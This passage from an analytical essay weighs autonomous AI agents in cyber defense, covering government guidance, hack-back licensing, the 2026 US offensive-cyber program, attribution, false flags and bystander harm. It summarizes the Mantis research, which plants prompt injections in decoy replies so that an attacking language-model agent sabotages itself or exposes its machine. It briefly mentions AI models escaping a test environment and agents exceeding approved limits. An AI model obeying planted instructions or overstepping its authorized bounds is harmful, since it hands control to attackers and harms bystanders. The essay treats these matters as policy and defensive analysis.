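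The exercise is weak evidence that agents should have more freedom. Its premise was that attackers were outpacing people, so participants could hardly have concluded that human speed was enough. Many of the executives' companies sell security or AI products. Nobody attacked a real or simulated network, no agent defended one, and Breaking Defense reported that the discussion gave no definitive answers. The exercise does show what Army leaders were considering. They also planned to test tools in two cyber defense units, in pilots lasting 30 to 90 days. Those pilots could produce much better evidence, especially if the Army counted mistaken actions as well as attacks stopped.

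### What governments advise

Official guidance supports a cautious form of preset autonomy. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate tells organizations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It suggests AI could run several response playbooks at machine speed when many incidents happen at once. In uncertain cases, the AI would propose containment for people to review.

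However, the same document calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Suspending an account changes a system's state, so read literally, the document requires approval even for that. The agencies probably mean to exempt small, reversible changes, but a hospital's lawyers might want the exemption stated explicitly.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is stricter. It covers all kinds of agents and says organizations should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out an agent with power over a medication-records server. It suggests requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a human to agree as well when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents is a weaker safeguard if they all run on the same model, because they may share its mistakes.

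Industrial control requires even more care because errors there can injure people. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which advises operators to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment when no human is in the loop, and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agent in the power-grid scenario mostly stays within these limits because it can't change the relays. Rerouting control traffic comes closer to exceeding them, since a delayed command could affect the equipment.

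After OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organizations should start with lower-risk uses. It still expected agents to become a "force multiplier" for defenders, but wanted their autonomy to increase only as confidence and assurance mature. This is hard to reconcile with the Army's continuum, in which autonomy increases with danger, because a war could start long before anyone has good evidence that the agents are ready. Supporters of the continuum would have to test the wartime settings in peacetime, on realistic copies of the networks, and use only those that passed.

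NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 blog post by Dave Chismon, argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do, and quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. The UK is exploring a shared approach. teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence* describes a plan for a common framework of approved AI processes and tools. A small hospital could start from these instead of writing every rule itself, though it would still have to identify the servers its wards can't do without.

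### Where preset bounds could fail

Critics of preset autonomy object that nobody can foresee every situation. Supporters answer that the rules govern the agent's responses, so they needn't describe every attack. An agent can isolate a computer infected with previously unseen ransomware, and if it can't classify something, it falls back to basic containment and calls a person. This answer works well for new attacks on a familiar network.

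Preset autonomy works less well when the network changes. If a hospital moves its laboratory system onto a server that the rules still list as a spare, the agent may disconnect the laboratory while following its instructions perfectly. Regular reviews would catch some of these errors, as would requiring staff to update the agent's rules whenever they change what a server does. Someone still has to do this tedious work, because the agent's safety depends on how accurate the hospital's equipment list is.

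Wartime settings may also outlast the war. States attack each other's networks in peacetime too, so it may be unclear when a cyber conflict has ended. An official who restores the stricter limits could also expect blame for the next breach, but no blame for leaving them loose. As with individual actions, supporters can limit wartime authority to containment and have it lapse on a fixed date unless a named official renews it in writing. This makes renewal a visible decision, but an official who fears blame can keep signing. An independent reviewer with access to the logs would be a stronger check.

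The most serious objection to this view is that an action inside the network can have effects outside it. If the hospital's laboratory also tests blood for nearby family doctors, isolating its server interrupts their work as well. Yazdinejad and colleagues accept this problem, so they want agents to hand decisions over to people when outsiders may be affected, and they want neighboring operators to agree on procedures in advance. The hospital would classify the laboratory server by who depends on it and require approval to disconnect it, even though it is in the hospital's own basement.

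That helps only with dependencies the hospital knows about. A family doctor may have built a booking tool on top of the laboratory's system without telling anyone, and the agent's data would not show it. Short time limits and quick reversal reduce the harm in such cases. So does a phone number the doctor can call, as long as the person who answers has the authority to overrule the agent.

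## The case for acting against attackers' own systems

Containing an attack can protect one hospital but leave the attackers free to attack another. In June 2024 the Russian ransomware group Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs pathology services for the main hospitals in south London. The hospitals cancelled more than 800 operations, and the health service appealed nationally for blood donors. RUSI's *An Accreditation Model for Private Sector Offensive Cyber Operations*, a 2026 essay by a fellow at the London defense think tank, recounts that private security firms identified the group within days, mapped its servers and tracked the stolen patient data. British law barred the firms from interfering.

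Supporters of acting outside the network want the law to let defenders go further. In the earlier example, the hospital's agent could take over the controlling server and send the ransomware a command to stop, which might also protect the gang's other victims.

Supporters of acting against attackers' own systems mainly complain that attackers risk too little. A gang that fails against one network loses some work and tries another. Matt Pearl, in *Should the United States Adopt a “Hack-Back” Cyber Strategy?*, a debate published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, blames the structure of cyberspace. He argues that attacks cross borders easily, hostile states shelter the people who launch them, newcomers need little training, and populous states can recruit hackers in large numbers. He challenges his opponents to name any period when the government of an open society came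 close to dealing with the harm these attacks do to ordinary citizens.

Governments are also short of people. The RUSI essay notes that Britain recorded 204 nationally significant incidents in its 2025 review, more than double the previous year's total, while its National Cyber Force, which runs offensive operations, is not yet fully staffed. US Cyber Command has struggled to raise enough forces for its existing missions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to a White House figure cited in eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*.

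Large technology firms have sometimes found the machines behind an attack and broken into them. Glosson (2015), in *Active Defense*, a paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, describes how Google entered a server that hackers had used against it in the Operation Aurora campaign. Google found evidence there of attacks on other American companies and passed it to the authorities. After the Koobface gang attacked Facebook in 2011, the company seized the gang's main server, copied the evidence and disabled the machine. Glosson also describes how researchers in 2008 found a way to make the malware behind Kraken, a botnet of 400,000 computers, delete itself from many of them, but didn't use it because they weren't sure the law allowed it.

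These cases show what skilled people can do when they have time to investigate. They are weak evidence that a program could do the same when it must decide in minutes, and they may not be typical, since companies have more reason to publicize successes than failures. Disruption can go wrong even with a court's permission. In one Microsoft takedown that the RUSI essay mentions, millions of legitimate web addresses stopped working properly.

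Pearl, Glosson and the RUSI essay all discuss human teams. An advocate of autonomous agents could add that attackers change servers often, so a defender who waits a week for permission may find nothing left to disrupt. Glosson similarly thinks government permits might work against long campaigns but would come too late for one-off attacks.

### Proposals to license hacking back

The best-known American proposal is the Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. Both versions died in committee. The bill would have given victims a defense against federal hacking charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, watch what he did or interrupt the attack. They would have had to notify the FBI first. It would not have protected anyone who destroyed other people's data or broke into an intermediary's computer,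 one the attacker used but did not own. The clinic's computer in the hospital example would probably have counted as an intermediary.

Glosson would allow more and rely on compensation to keep firms careful. A firm could disrupt or destroy the attacker's own systems, but it could only look around an intermediary's network, and only if the attacker had used that network very recently and the firm couldn't feasibly get the owner's cooperation. The firm would also be strictly liable for misdirected action and would pay for the harm however careful it had been. Glosson compares these mistakes to car accidents, where drivers can't negotiate in advance with the strangers they may hit, so the law makes the driver at fault pay afterward.

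Strict liability would give a firm a good reason to restrain its agent. Outsiders' losses would become part of *C*, the cost of a mistake in the earlier formula for when an agent should act alone, so the agent would need more confidence to do so. But the incentive works only if the injured party finds out who did the damage, can sue, and has suffered a loss that money can repair. A small clinic abroad, for example, might never learn why its server failed.

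Pearl wants the government to accredit and closely regulate security firms that would hack back for victims. Each firm would have to prove its technical skill, including its accuracy in attributing attacks, and hold funds or insurance to compensate bystanders. The government could also require firms to present their evidence to the relevant agencies before acting. If a firm relied on an AI agent, one accuracy test would not be enough, because every new version of the model might make different mistakes.

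The RUSI essay proposes three tiers of permission for British firms. The lowest would let them map attackers' servers, the middle would let them engage with those servers to gather intelligence, and the highest would let them disrupt the servers, with government sign-off and a review afterward. The proposal is modeled on CHECK, a scheme under which the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to do sensitive security work on government systems and critical infrastructure. CHECK is a limited precedent because the owners of those systems have agreed to the work. It also requires security clearance for every practitioner, and an AI agent has no obvious equivalent. When the essay appeared, no allied country had enacted such a scheme, and France had explicitly opposed the idea.

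### Kello's assessment and the CSIS rebuttal

In *Private Sector Cyberweapons*, Kello, a political scientist at Oxford, agrees with much of what advocates say about the problem. He describes a "sovereignty gap", meaning that businesses can no longer count on the state to protect them from every relevant threat. He sees several possible benefits in letting businesses act outside their own networks. They could stop attacks before they arrive, governments could draw on skills they can't afford to hire, and a multinational's home countries wouldn't have to settle which of them should respond. States could also deny their own operations more plausibly, although a government that licenses a firm and approves its operations would struggle to do so.

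Kello nevertheless concludes that the risks are greater and that civilian cyber defense should remain reactive. One of his arguments is that a license would be least useful against attackers in hostile countries, where victims most need it. In a friendly country, the police would probably help, so the victim has little reason to break in. A hostile country is less likely to help and more likely to punish the intrusion. Pearl thinks the United States should ignore complaints from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea unless they present concrete evidence of harm to innocent parties. Diplomats may be able to ignore such complaints, but a company with employees in China has more to lose.

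Kello also expects harm to bystanders, but he considers unintended conflict the gravest danger. In one of his scenarios, two governments are trying to end an exchange of cyberattacks while private firms on both sides keep attacking. Each government mistakes the strikes by the other side's firms for that government's policy. An agent that never received the order to stop could cause the same mistake.

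Pearl considers such scenarios speculative and thinks hacking back might as easily deter attackers. He would let expert firms try it, then change the rules or reverse course if the consequences were unacceptable. That approach is reasonable for policies whose harms a government can undo, but ending the program would not end a conflict it had started. Retaliation has happened at least once. *License to Hack?* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that after the disruption of an operation called Flax Typhoon, hackers based in China retaliated with a flood of traffic and stopped only when they learned that their target was the FBI. A private company couldn't count on the same restraint.

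Alexander Klimburg, who answers Pearl in the CSIS debate, points out that police and companies already cooperate against attackers, so the choice is not between hacking back and leaving them alone. In an operation made public in 2023, for example, the FBI broke into the Hive ransomware group's network and recovered the keys that victims needed to unlock their files. Klimburg would give this cooperation more money and flexibility. He thinks that licensing companies to act on their own, or letting them destroy criminals' data, would add a lot of risk for little benefit.

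He also says that a server captured by a license holder always belongs to another victim, and that taking it over can further disrupt its normal work. However, attackers also rent servers. He says the server probably holds data stolen from many companies, so a French manufacturer looking for its own files could end up with an American rival's trade secrets. A human investigator might see the problem and call a lawyer, but an agent told to recover stolen files might copy everything.

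### The US program of August 2026

On March 6, 2026 the White House published a seven-page cyber strategy that promised to "unleash" the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). The strategy also promised to adopt and promote agentic AI "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption", as SecurityWeek quotes it. That sentence doesn't specify whose networks the agents would disrupt or who would approve it. The sentence before it, which Cyber Daily also quotes, is about AI tools that detect, divert and deceive attackers, all of which a defender can do on its own network. But because the strategy also promises to disrupt adversaries' networks, "disruption" could easily include attacks by agents. The RUSI essay reports that the National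 Cyber Director later said the strategy did not refer to offensive operations by private companies.

Five months later, on August 12, the president signed a memorandum ordering a program for such operations. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) provides for vetted American companies to spy on, disrupt or destroy the computer systems of foreign criminal groups. The companies work under contract to the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, each of which appoints one of the program's two directors. The hospital would get no new right to respond itself, but it could give its evidence to a participating company, which would propose an operation and wait for permission.

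Lawyers disagree about whether the White House program authorizing companies to conduct cyber surveillance and disruption is hacking back. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) uses the term in its title. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, consider the program closer to traditional defense contracting, because companies would act only under government direction. Hack-back advocates have long wanted to legalize the same acts, so the disagreement is about who is responsible for them. The program appears to rely on a law enforcement exemption in US anti-hacking law, but no court has squarely applied that exemption to private contractors.

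The directors had until October 11 to establish operating procedures. On October 15, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved how to pay or protect companies. The memorandum doesn't require the government to publish the procedures, and parts of them must conform to a classified annex, so outsiders may never see them in full. The first status report is due to two White House officials by February 8, 2027. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) doubts that executives of companies able to operate at scale will accept such ill-defined legal and operational risks.

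### Could an agent follow the program's rules?

The memorandum does not mention autonomous agents. It tells the program's coordination center to use automation to "streamline Program elements" where appropriate, which might mean little more than processing paperwork faster. Crowell & Moring warn that companies using AI agents would be more likely to exceed what the government approved, and could incur penalties "at machine speed". Cooper and Chertoff add that if an agent bypassed its limits, it would be acting outside government supervision, which could leave the company using it liable. The memorandum's rules are still a useful test of which limits software can follow and which depend on human judgment.

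The directors must review every operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. A software gateway between the agent and the internet could enforce this without any judgment by the agent, by blocking all access to outside systems until the directors had signed the plan. How much this restrains the agent depends on what the plan contains. The memorandum calls it a "package" but doesn't define the word, and Cooper and Chertoff think it probably means a proposal with targets and procedures. If the package names one server and one action, the agent has almost no discretion, and humans in effect approve every consequential action. But a package could also cover whatever servers a gang uses over the next month, in which case the agent would choose the targets and the directors' approval would restrain it much less.

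**Critical Outcomes.** The directors may not approve operations that result in "Critical Outcomes", defined as actions likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff point out that it is unclear from the text whether anyone else may approve such operations. An agent can't apply this definition from network traffic alone, because the clinic's computer looks like any other server and deciding what counts as a use of force requires legal judgment. Designers could substitute a cruder rule, such as a ban on acting against any address registered to a hospital or a power company. That would help, but it would miss a clinic that rents its server under another name.

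The word "likely" also doesn't limit the total risk from many operations. Suppose each operation has a 5% chance of seriously injuring someone. No single operation is likely to do so, so the directors could approve them all. But after 20 independent operations, the chance of at least one serious injury is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Agents might finish 20 operations in an afternoon, when a human team might need months. A program that used agents would therefore need a limit on total risk as well as on the risk of each operation.

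A company that discovers it has gone beyond the approved parameters must stop, notify the coordination center immediately and carry out "minimization", which usually means limiting what it keeps and shares about people it wasn't supposed to target. The memorandum's examples of going beyond the parameters are unintentionally targeting an American, a system in the United States or a system under an American's control. An agent can stop faster than a person if it recognizes that it has gone too far. But while software can estimate where a server is, it usually can't determine the nationality of the person who controls it. Stopping halfway through a change could also leave a system broken, so the plan should specify a safe state in which to leave it.

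This duty might not protect the clinic. If the directors had approved disabling the clinic's server, the agent would stay within the approved parameters by disabling it, even if patients suffered. A separate rule requires the company to notify the center if it reasonably believes that an operation may result in a Critical Outcome, but somebody would first have to realize that the server belonged to a clinic.

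The departments may require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. Aspen Digital compares this to the conditions that shipowners faced in the Revolutionary War. A bond can deter people but not an agent, which has no money to lose. Designers could subtract a penalty from the agent's reward instead, but the agent might then break the limit whenever it expected to gain more than the penalty. The bond makes more sense as pressure on the managers who decide how much freedom the agent gets. A million dollars may not deter a large defense contractor, though the departments can ask for more.

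The program may target only foreign groups that are neither an institutional part of a foreign government nor wholly operated under its direction. Officials must presume that a group meets this test unless "clear intelligence" establishes a connection. This is probably the easiest of the rules to write into software and the most dangerous to automate, because an agent that knew almost nothing about a group would classify it as a permissible target. An official who notices that the evidence is thin can ask an intelligence agency for more, but a company's agent may have no access to the classified files that would answer the question.

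The exclusion is also narrower than it may sound. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes state-associated groups as off limits, but the text leaves room to target a gang that takes some orders from an intelligence service but otherwise steals for itself. This matters especially in Russia, where the line between criminal hackers and the government is hard to draw (DiMolfetta, 2026, *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*).

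CSIS warns that telling the two apart could take months. It recommends that officials give companies a whitelist of permitted targets and start with a pilot program, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. A whitelist would suit an agent much better than the presumption does, because people would decide beforehand which groups the agent could target. The agent would still have to work out whether a particular server belonged to one of those groups.

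### Prototypes that counterattack AI intruders

Researchers have already automated a form of hacking back against attacks by AI agents. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese describe a prototype called Mantis, which runs decoy services that look easy to break into. When Mantis detects an automated attack, it uses prompt injection, planting instructions for the intruder's language model in the decoys' replies. Depending on the mode, these instructions lead the intruder either to disrupt its own operation or to compromise the attacker's machine, which gives the defender a way in. The researchers report that Mantis was more than 95% effective against attacks driven by language models.

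That result comes from experiments with 2024 models, and the method depends on a language model reading the planted text, so it would do little against a person carrying out the attack by hand. Newer models may resist better, although the 2025 test of prompt-injection defenses that Dotterrer and colleagues cite suggests that the weakness persists. An attacker could also run its agent on a disposable machine, where a successful counterattack would capture nothing of value.

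A hospital could use the first mode even under a rule that confined its agent to its own network, because the decoys are its own and the intruder takes the remaining steps itself. The second mode gives the hospital access to somebody else's computer. Mantis can do this without knowing who the intruder is, since the counterattack reaches whatever machine the intruder is running on. If that machine belongs to the clinic, the hospital has helped to break into the clinic's computer.

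## Whether an agent can know who is attacking

Mantis counterattacks without identifying anyone, but most forms of hacking back require the defender to know whom it will hit. People disagree about whether that is possible partly because they use "attribution" to refer to three different questions.

| Question | Answer in the hospital example | Responses that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine sent the traffic? | The computer at the foreign address | Blocking the address |
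| Who controls that machine? | The attackers, although a clinic owns it and still uses it | Taking over or disabling the machine |
| Which group or state is responsible? | Nobody knows yet | Punishment, sanctions or public blame |

The hospital's agent can usually identify the sending machine from its own traffic records. A sender can forge the return address on a flood of junk data, but infected computers that take orders from a server need a two-way connection to it, so the server's address must be real. The agent must still judge whether the traffic is hostile, but it can do so from behavior inside the hospital's own network, where it has the most data. It needs to know only these two things to contain the attack, because blocking the server cuts off its orders whether criminals rented it or stole it. The clinic loses nothing from the block unless it also does business with the hospital.

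Before hacking back, the agent needs to know at least who controls the machine, because disabling it will harm anyone who relies on it. A hosting company knows who rents a server, and the owner knows what else runs on it, but the hospital sees only the connections to its own computers. It could learn more by breaking into the machine, but that would already be hacking back.

Defenders can interrupt an attack without knowing which group or state is behind it, but they need to know if they hope to deter attackers, because the pressure has to fall on the right people. Companies in the US program of August 2026 also need to know, because they may not target arms of a foreign government.

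### How analysts identify attackers

Analysts try to identify attackers mostly by looking for resemblances to earlier attacks. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, list shared techniques, reused servers and addresses, and habits such as the attackers' language and working rhythm. Government agencies may also have intercepted messages or informants. According to Lin, technical evidence can suggest a culprit almost at once, but with very low certainty, and slower investigation raises that certainty without ever making it complete. An agent that responds within minutes has to work with the earliest and weakest evidence.

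In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into a series of US military computers. Officials suspected Iraq because of the political situation and because some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Within weeks, investigators, who code-named the case Solar Sunrise, found that the intruders were two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had coached them. The intruders had gone through other people's machines, but they do not seem to have been trying to frame Iraq.

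Other attackers plant false evidence. In February 2018, a program called Olympic Destroyer wiped computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from the NATO-accredited research center CCDCOE, reports that within days, teams around the world had found features in the program that they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea. Shared features are a weak clue even when nobody has planted them because, as Cisco's threat research group Talos points out, attackers reuse code just as other programmers do.

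The best clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, called the Rich header, in most Windows programs, listing the components that went into them. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one from a Lazarus program. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, explains how analysts showed that the header was forged. It was typical of a program built with an old tool, Visual Studio 6, but the code referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that tool was current and began with a routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The analysts also found another copy of the wiper, apparently built in a hurry just after the attack, in which the attackers had forgotten to fake the header.

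Kaspersky's accounts differ about how close the trick came to working. *The Olympic False Flag* says that researchers preliminarily concluded that Lazarus was responsible, while Securelist says that the match seemed "too good to be true" from the start. In both accounts people checked the match by hand, whereas software that only compared fingerprints would have found a perfect match. Rascagneres and Lee concluded in *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* that, without help from traditional intelligence, the evidence was contradictory and could not establish who was responsible. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

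Turla, a hacking group with suspected links to Russia, used another group's own tools and servers, almost certainly without that group's knowledge. *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), an advisory by Britain's NCSC and the US National Security Agency, describes how Turla acquired tools that were very likely Iranian, along with the keys to operate them. Turla scanned machines in at least 35 countries for back doors that Iranian hackers might have left. It also entered the Iranians' control servers and used them to deliver its own software to victims.

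The NCSC said the attacks would have looked Iranian to the victims. A victim who traced one to its control server would have found a genuine Iranian server, with no forged header to reveal the deception. Computer Weekly reports that the British and American findings followed a two-year investigation. Disabling the server might still have interrupted an attack, but a state that did so as a warning would have warned the wrong government.

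### Tests of language models

Researchers often test attribution by giving a model a report about an attack, with the group's name removed, and asking who did it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on two such tests. On the 50 questions in CTI-Bench, GPT-5.4 named the right group 74% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 86% of the time. On *AthenaBench* (2025), which had already found commercial models weak at attribution, they scored 33% and 47%. Even with both tests graded the same way, each model scored 40 percentage points lower on AthenaBench. A model's accuracy evidently depends heavily on which attacks the test includes.

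CTI-Bench also has a looser scoring rule that gives credit for naming a related group, which raises the two models' scores to 86% and 94%. Naming a related group could help an analyst who is still investigating, but it would do little for someone whose server an agent had disabled because of that error.

Models identify attackers more accurately when they have extra knowledge about threats. In *CyLens* (2025), a small model specialized in threat intelligence named the right actor 84% of the time, compared with 40% for the much larger GPT-4o. In *AURA*, Rani and Shukla (2025) let models search a library of threat reports before answering. They report that combining this search with a team of specialized agents significantly improved attributions. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) examines a destructive attack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. The evidence overlapped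 with two units of Russian military intelligence, and ChatGPT pointed more strongly to the right one after Adamov and Carlsson fine-tuned it or gave it additional intelligence. They conclude that AI can solve the attribution problem with proper tuning, but one attack whose perpetrator they already knew is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

Models do worse when someone is trying to fool them. In tests by Meng and colleagues, GPT-5 linked attacks to the right actor 89% of the time, but its F1 score for detecting false flags was only 0.68, and none of the other 14 models scored higher. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that were correct with the share of actual false flags it found, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers also found that reused addresses and files lead models to see connections that aren't there, which is the mistake Turla's victims were likely to make.

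These tests are also easier than the agent's job. Some let the model choose an answer from a list. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft's threat intelligence division, points out that analysts almost never attribute an attack that way. Even without a list, a model that reads a finished report benefits from the investigators' work, while an agent responding to an ongoing attack has to start from raw logs.

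Three 2026 studies suggest how hard that is:

- *CyberClear* (2026) found that advanced agents still struggled to reconstruct a whole attack from long security logs. In one case a system using GPT-5.6-Terra misidentified which program had launched another, although the log recorded it correctly.
- *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) examined 19 false alarms that at least four models shared. In 18 of them the models relied heavily on the names of files, processes or tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "most damning evidence" in one case was a scheduled task called "clear_logs". Attackers can call their files whatever they like.
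- *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) asked language models which attack sessions came from the same attacker. They could do well on small sets that fitted into a single reading, but in the largest evaluation, where they read the sessions in batches, they did no better than chance.

An agent also needs to estimate accurately how likely its answer is to be right. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, had three models extract basic facts, including the attacker's name, from 350 full-length reports. The models gave different answers when asked again and were overconfident. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would need evidence of that before letting an agent act on a confidence estimate such as 95%.

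AI may also make imitation easier. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that develops security AI, told agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five state-linked groups from publicly available profiles. In ten attacks on a simulated company network, 55 to 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the real group's profile. The researchers argue that this is close enough for the attacks to be mistaken for the real group's work. A comparison with other groups' profiles would make the result stronger, since many groups share techniques, and the agents left out custom malware and encrypted control traffic. More important here, the agents opened with the same scanning and password guessing whichever group they were imitating, so a defender who had to decide early could not have told them apart.

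### How confident the agent must be

Suppose that 10% of the machines attacking a hospital belong to the attackers and the rest are hijacked from bystanders. A program that classifies the machines correctly flags 90% of the attackers' machines and wrongly flags 5% of the hijacked ones. Out of 1,000 machines, it flags 90 of the attackers' 100 and 45 of the 900 hijacked ones. Its vendor could truthfully advertise that it classifies 94.5% of machines correctly, but if an agent struck every flagged machine, a third of the strikes (45 out of 135) would hit bystanders' machines.

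Whether two in three is good enough depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is the attackers', *B* the benefit of a correct strike and *H* the harm of a wrong one. A strike has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*, so it pays only when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

This rule has the same form as the one for containment, but the numbers are likely to be much less favorable to striking. If *H* is twenty times *B*, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. Striking at a probability of two in three would then lose an average of 6*B* per strike. To reach the threshold while still catching 90% of the attackers' machines, the classifier could wrongly flag at most 0.5% of the hijacked ones, a tenth of its original rate.

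Nobody has measured the ratio of *H* to *B*, and it will vary. One reason to expect a high ratio is that *B* counts only the benefit a strike adds beyond containment. Once the hospital has blocked the server, disabling it may help the hospital little, while a wrong strike could close a clinic. If the server is attacking thousands of other victims, *B* is much larger and the threshold falls.

More evidence can raise *p* quickly. Suppose a second test has the same error rates as the first and makes independent errors. Of the machines the first test flagged, the second would flag 81 of the 90 that belong to attackers and about two of the 45 hijacked ones. A machine flagged by both tests would belong to an attacker about 97% of the time, which is above the threshold. But if an attacker can fake the clues behind both tests, the second adds very little.

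### Framing a third party

The calculation assumes that nobody is trying to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows what evidence the agent looks for, and how much of it is enough, can plant that evidence on a machine he chooses. For example, he can break into a third party's machine, copy a notorious gang's tools and settings onto it, and attack the hospital from there until the agent's confidence passes 95%. The agent then damages the third party, and the hospital takes the blame.

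Suppose attackers disguise 100 of the 900 hijacked machines as their own, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 40 of the other 800 hijacked machines and 90 machines that do belong to the attackers, so only 41% of flagged machines are the attackers' own. The agent would still estimate two in three, because it learned that figure from cases without disguised machines.

A higher threshold makes it harder to frame someone else but doesn't prevent it, since the attacker can plant more evidence. A forgery may match a known group better than the group's own new work does, as the copied header in Olympic Destroyer did. Keeping the threshold secret helps for a while, but attackers can buy the same security product and rehearse against it, or provoke small responses and see what triggers them. Attackers can also fool human analysts with planted evidence, but they can't rehearse against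 a particular analyst thousands of times, and she may ask who would gain from the strike.

The third party could be a state. Lin notes that an attacker might frame an innocent country by faking the source of an attack, in order to draw that country into a conflict. *H* could then be far larger than the harm to a clinic, and the threshold would be so close to certainty that an agent could hardly ever meet it.

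Attackers can abuse containment in the same way. They may get the hospital to block a supplier by attacking through the supplier's computer. The block is a nuisance and sometimes worse, but the supplier's computer still works, and the hospital can lift the block when the supplier calls.

### When confidence is justified

Advocates of hacking back can reply that investigators often identify criminal infrastructure with confidence. A gang may use the same servers against many victims for months, which gives researchers time to compare evidence and ask hosting companies who pays for them. Security firms mapped Qilin's servers within days of the attack on Synnovis. In such cases the 10% starting figure is far too low. If 70% of the suspected machines belonged to attackers, the same classifier would be right about 98% of the time when it flagged one.

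This is a good reply, but it mainly supports using lists that people compile before an attack. An agent could check a server against such a list without working out, during an attack, who controls it. Somebody would have to keep the list current, because criminals abandon servers and hosting companies rent the same addresses to new customers. Turla's operation also shows that a server can belong to one group of hackers while another is using it.

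Lin questions whether a defender needs to be certain who is attacking. He argues that police may use force against someone whom criminals have coerced into an armed robbery, because at that moment they only need to know that the person is a threat. By analogy, a victim might be justified in disabling a hijacked computer that is attacking them, even if its owner has done nothing wrong. On this view, the owner's innocence doesn't automatically make the strike a mistake, though the harm to the owner still counts against it.

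He also acknowledges that the analogy is weak if the cyberattacker is no longer at the scene, because striking back is then more like shooting at a robber who is running away. He adds that none of this excuses a counterattack by someone who did not try to identify the attacker.

His argument is strongest when striking is the only way to stop the harm. For instance, if thousands of hijacked machines are flooding the hospital's internet connection, the hospital may be unable to block the traffic at its own end, although its internet provider often can. The argument is much weaker for the ransomware server, which the hospital can cut off by blocking one address. Uncertainty about the attacker doesn't rule out every strike, but a defender who strikes despite it has to accept that some of the machines it hits will belong to innocent people, and to ask how badly the strike would hurt them.

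## Whether harm to bystanders can be kept small

Autonomous agents are too new to have much of a record on harm to bystanders. The best evidence comes from attempts, or apparent attempts, by people and simpler software to protect computers. Some caused more disruption than the attack they were fighting, while others cleaned thousands of strangers' machines with little reported harm.

### Four defenses that hurt bystanders

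In August 2003 Blaster, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared a week later. It broke in through the same flaw, removed Blaster and installed the patch, but it also clogged the networks it spread through. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 US Navy computers nearly stopped. In Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), a Navy captain called it "an unintentional denial-of-service attack". The State Department's system for checking visa applicants against lists of suspected terrorists went down for a few hours, according to *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*.

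Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *white worms don't work*, blame Welchia's faulty scanner. Blaster probed for new victims slowly, whereas Welchia flooded its local network with probes. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* instead blames too many computers on one network downloading the patch at once. In both explanations, something harmless on one computer became harmful on thousands. Welchia's author may not have meant well. Weaver and Ellis note that the worm left a back door on the machines it patched, and they think its real purpose was to remove a competitor.

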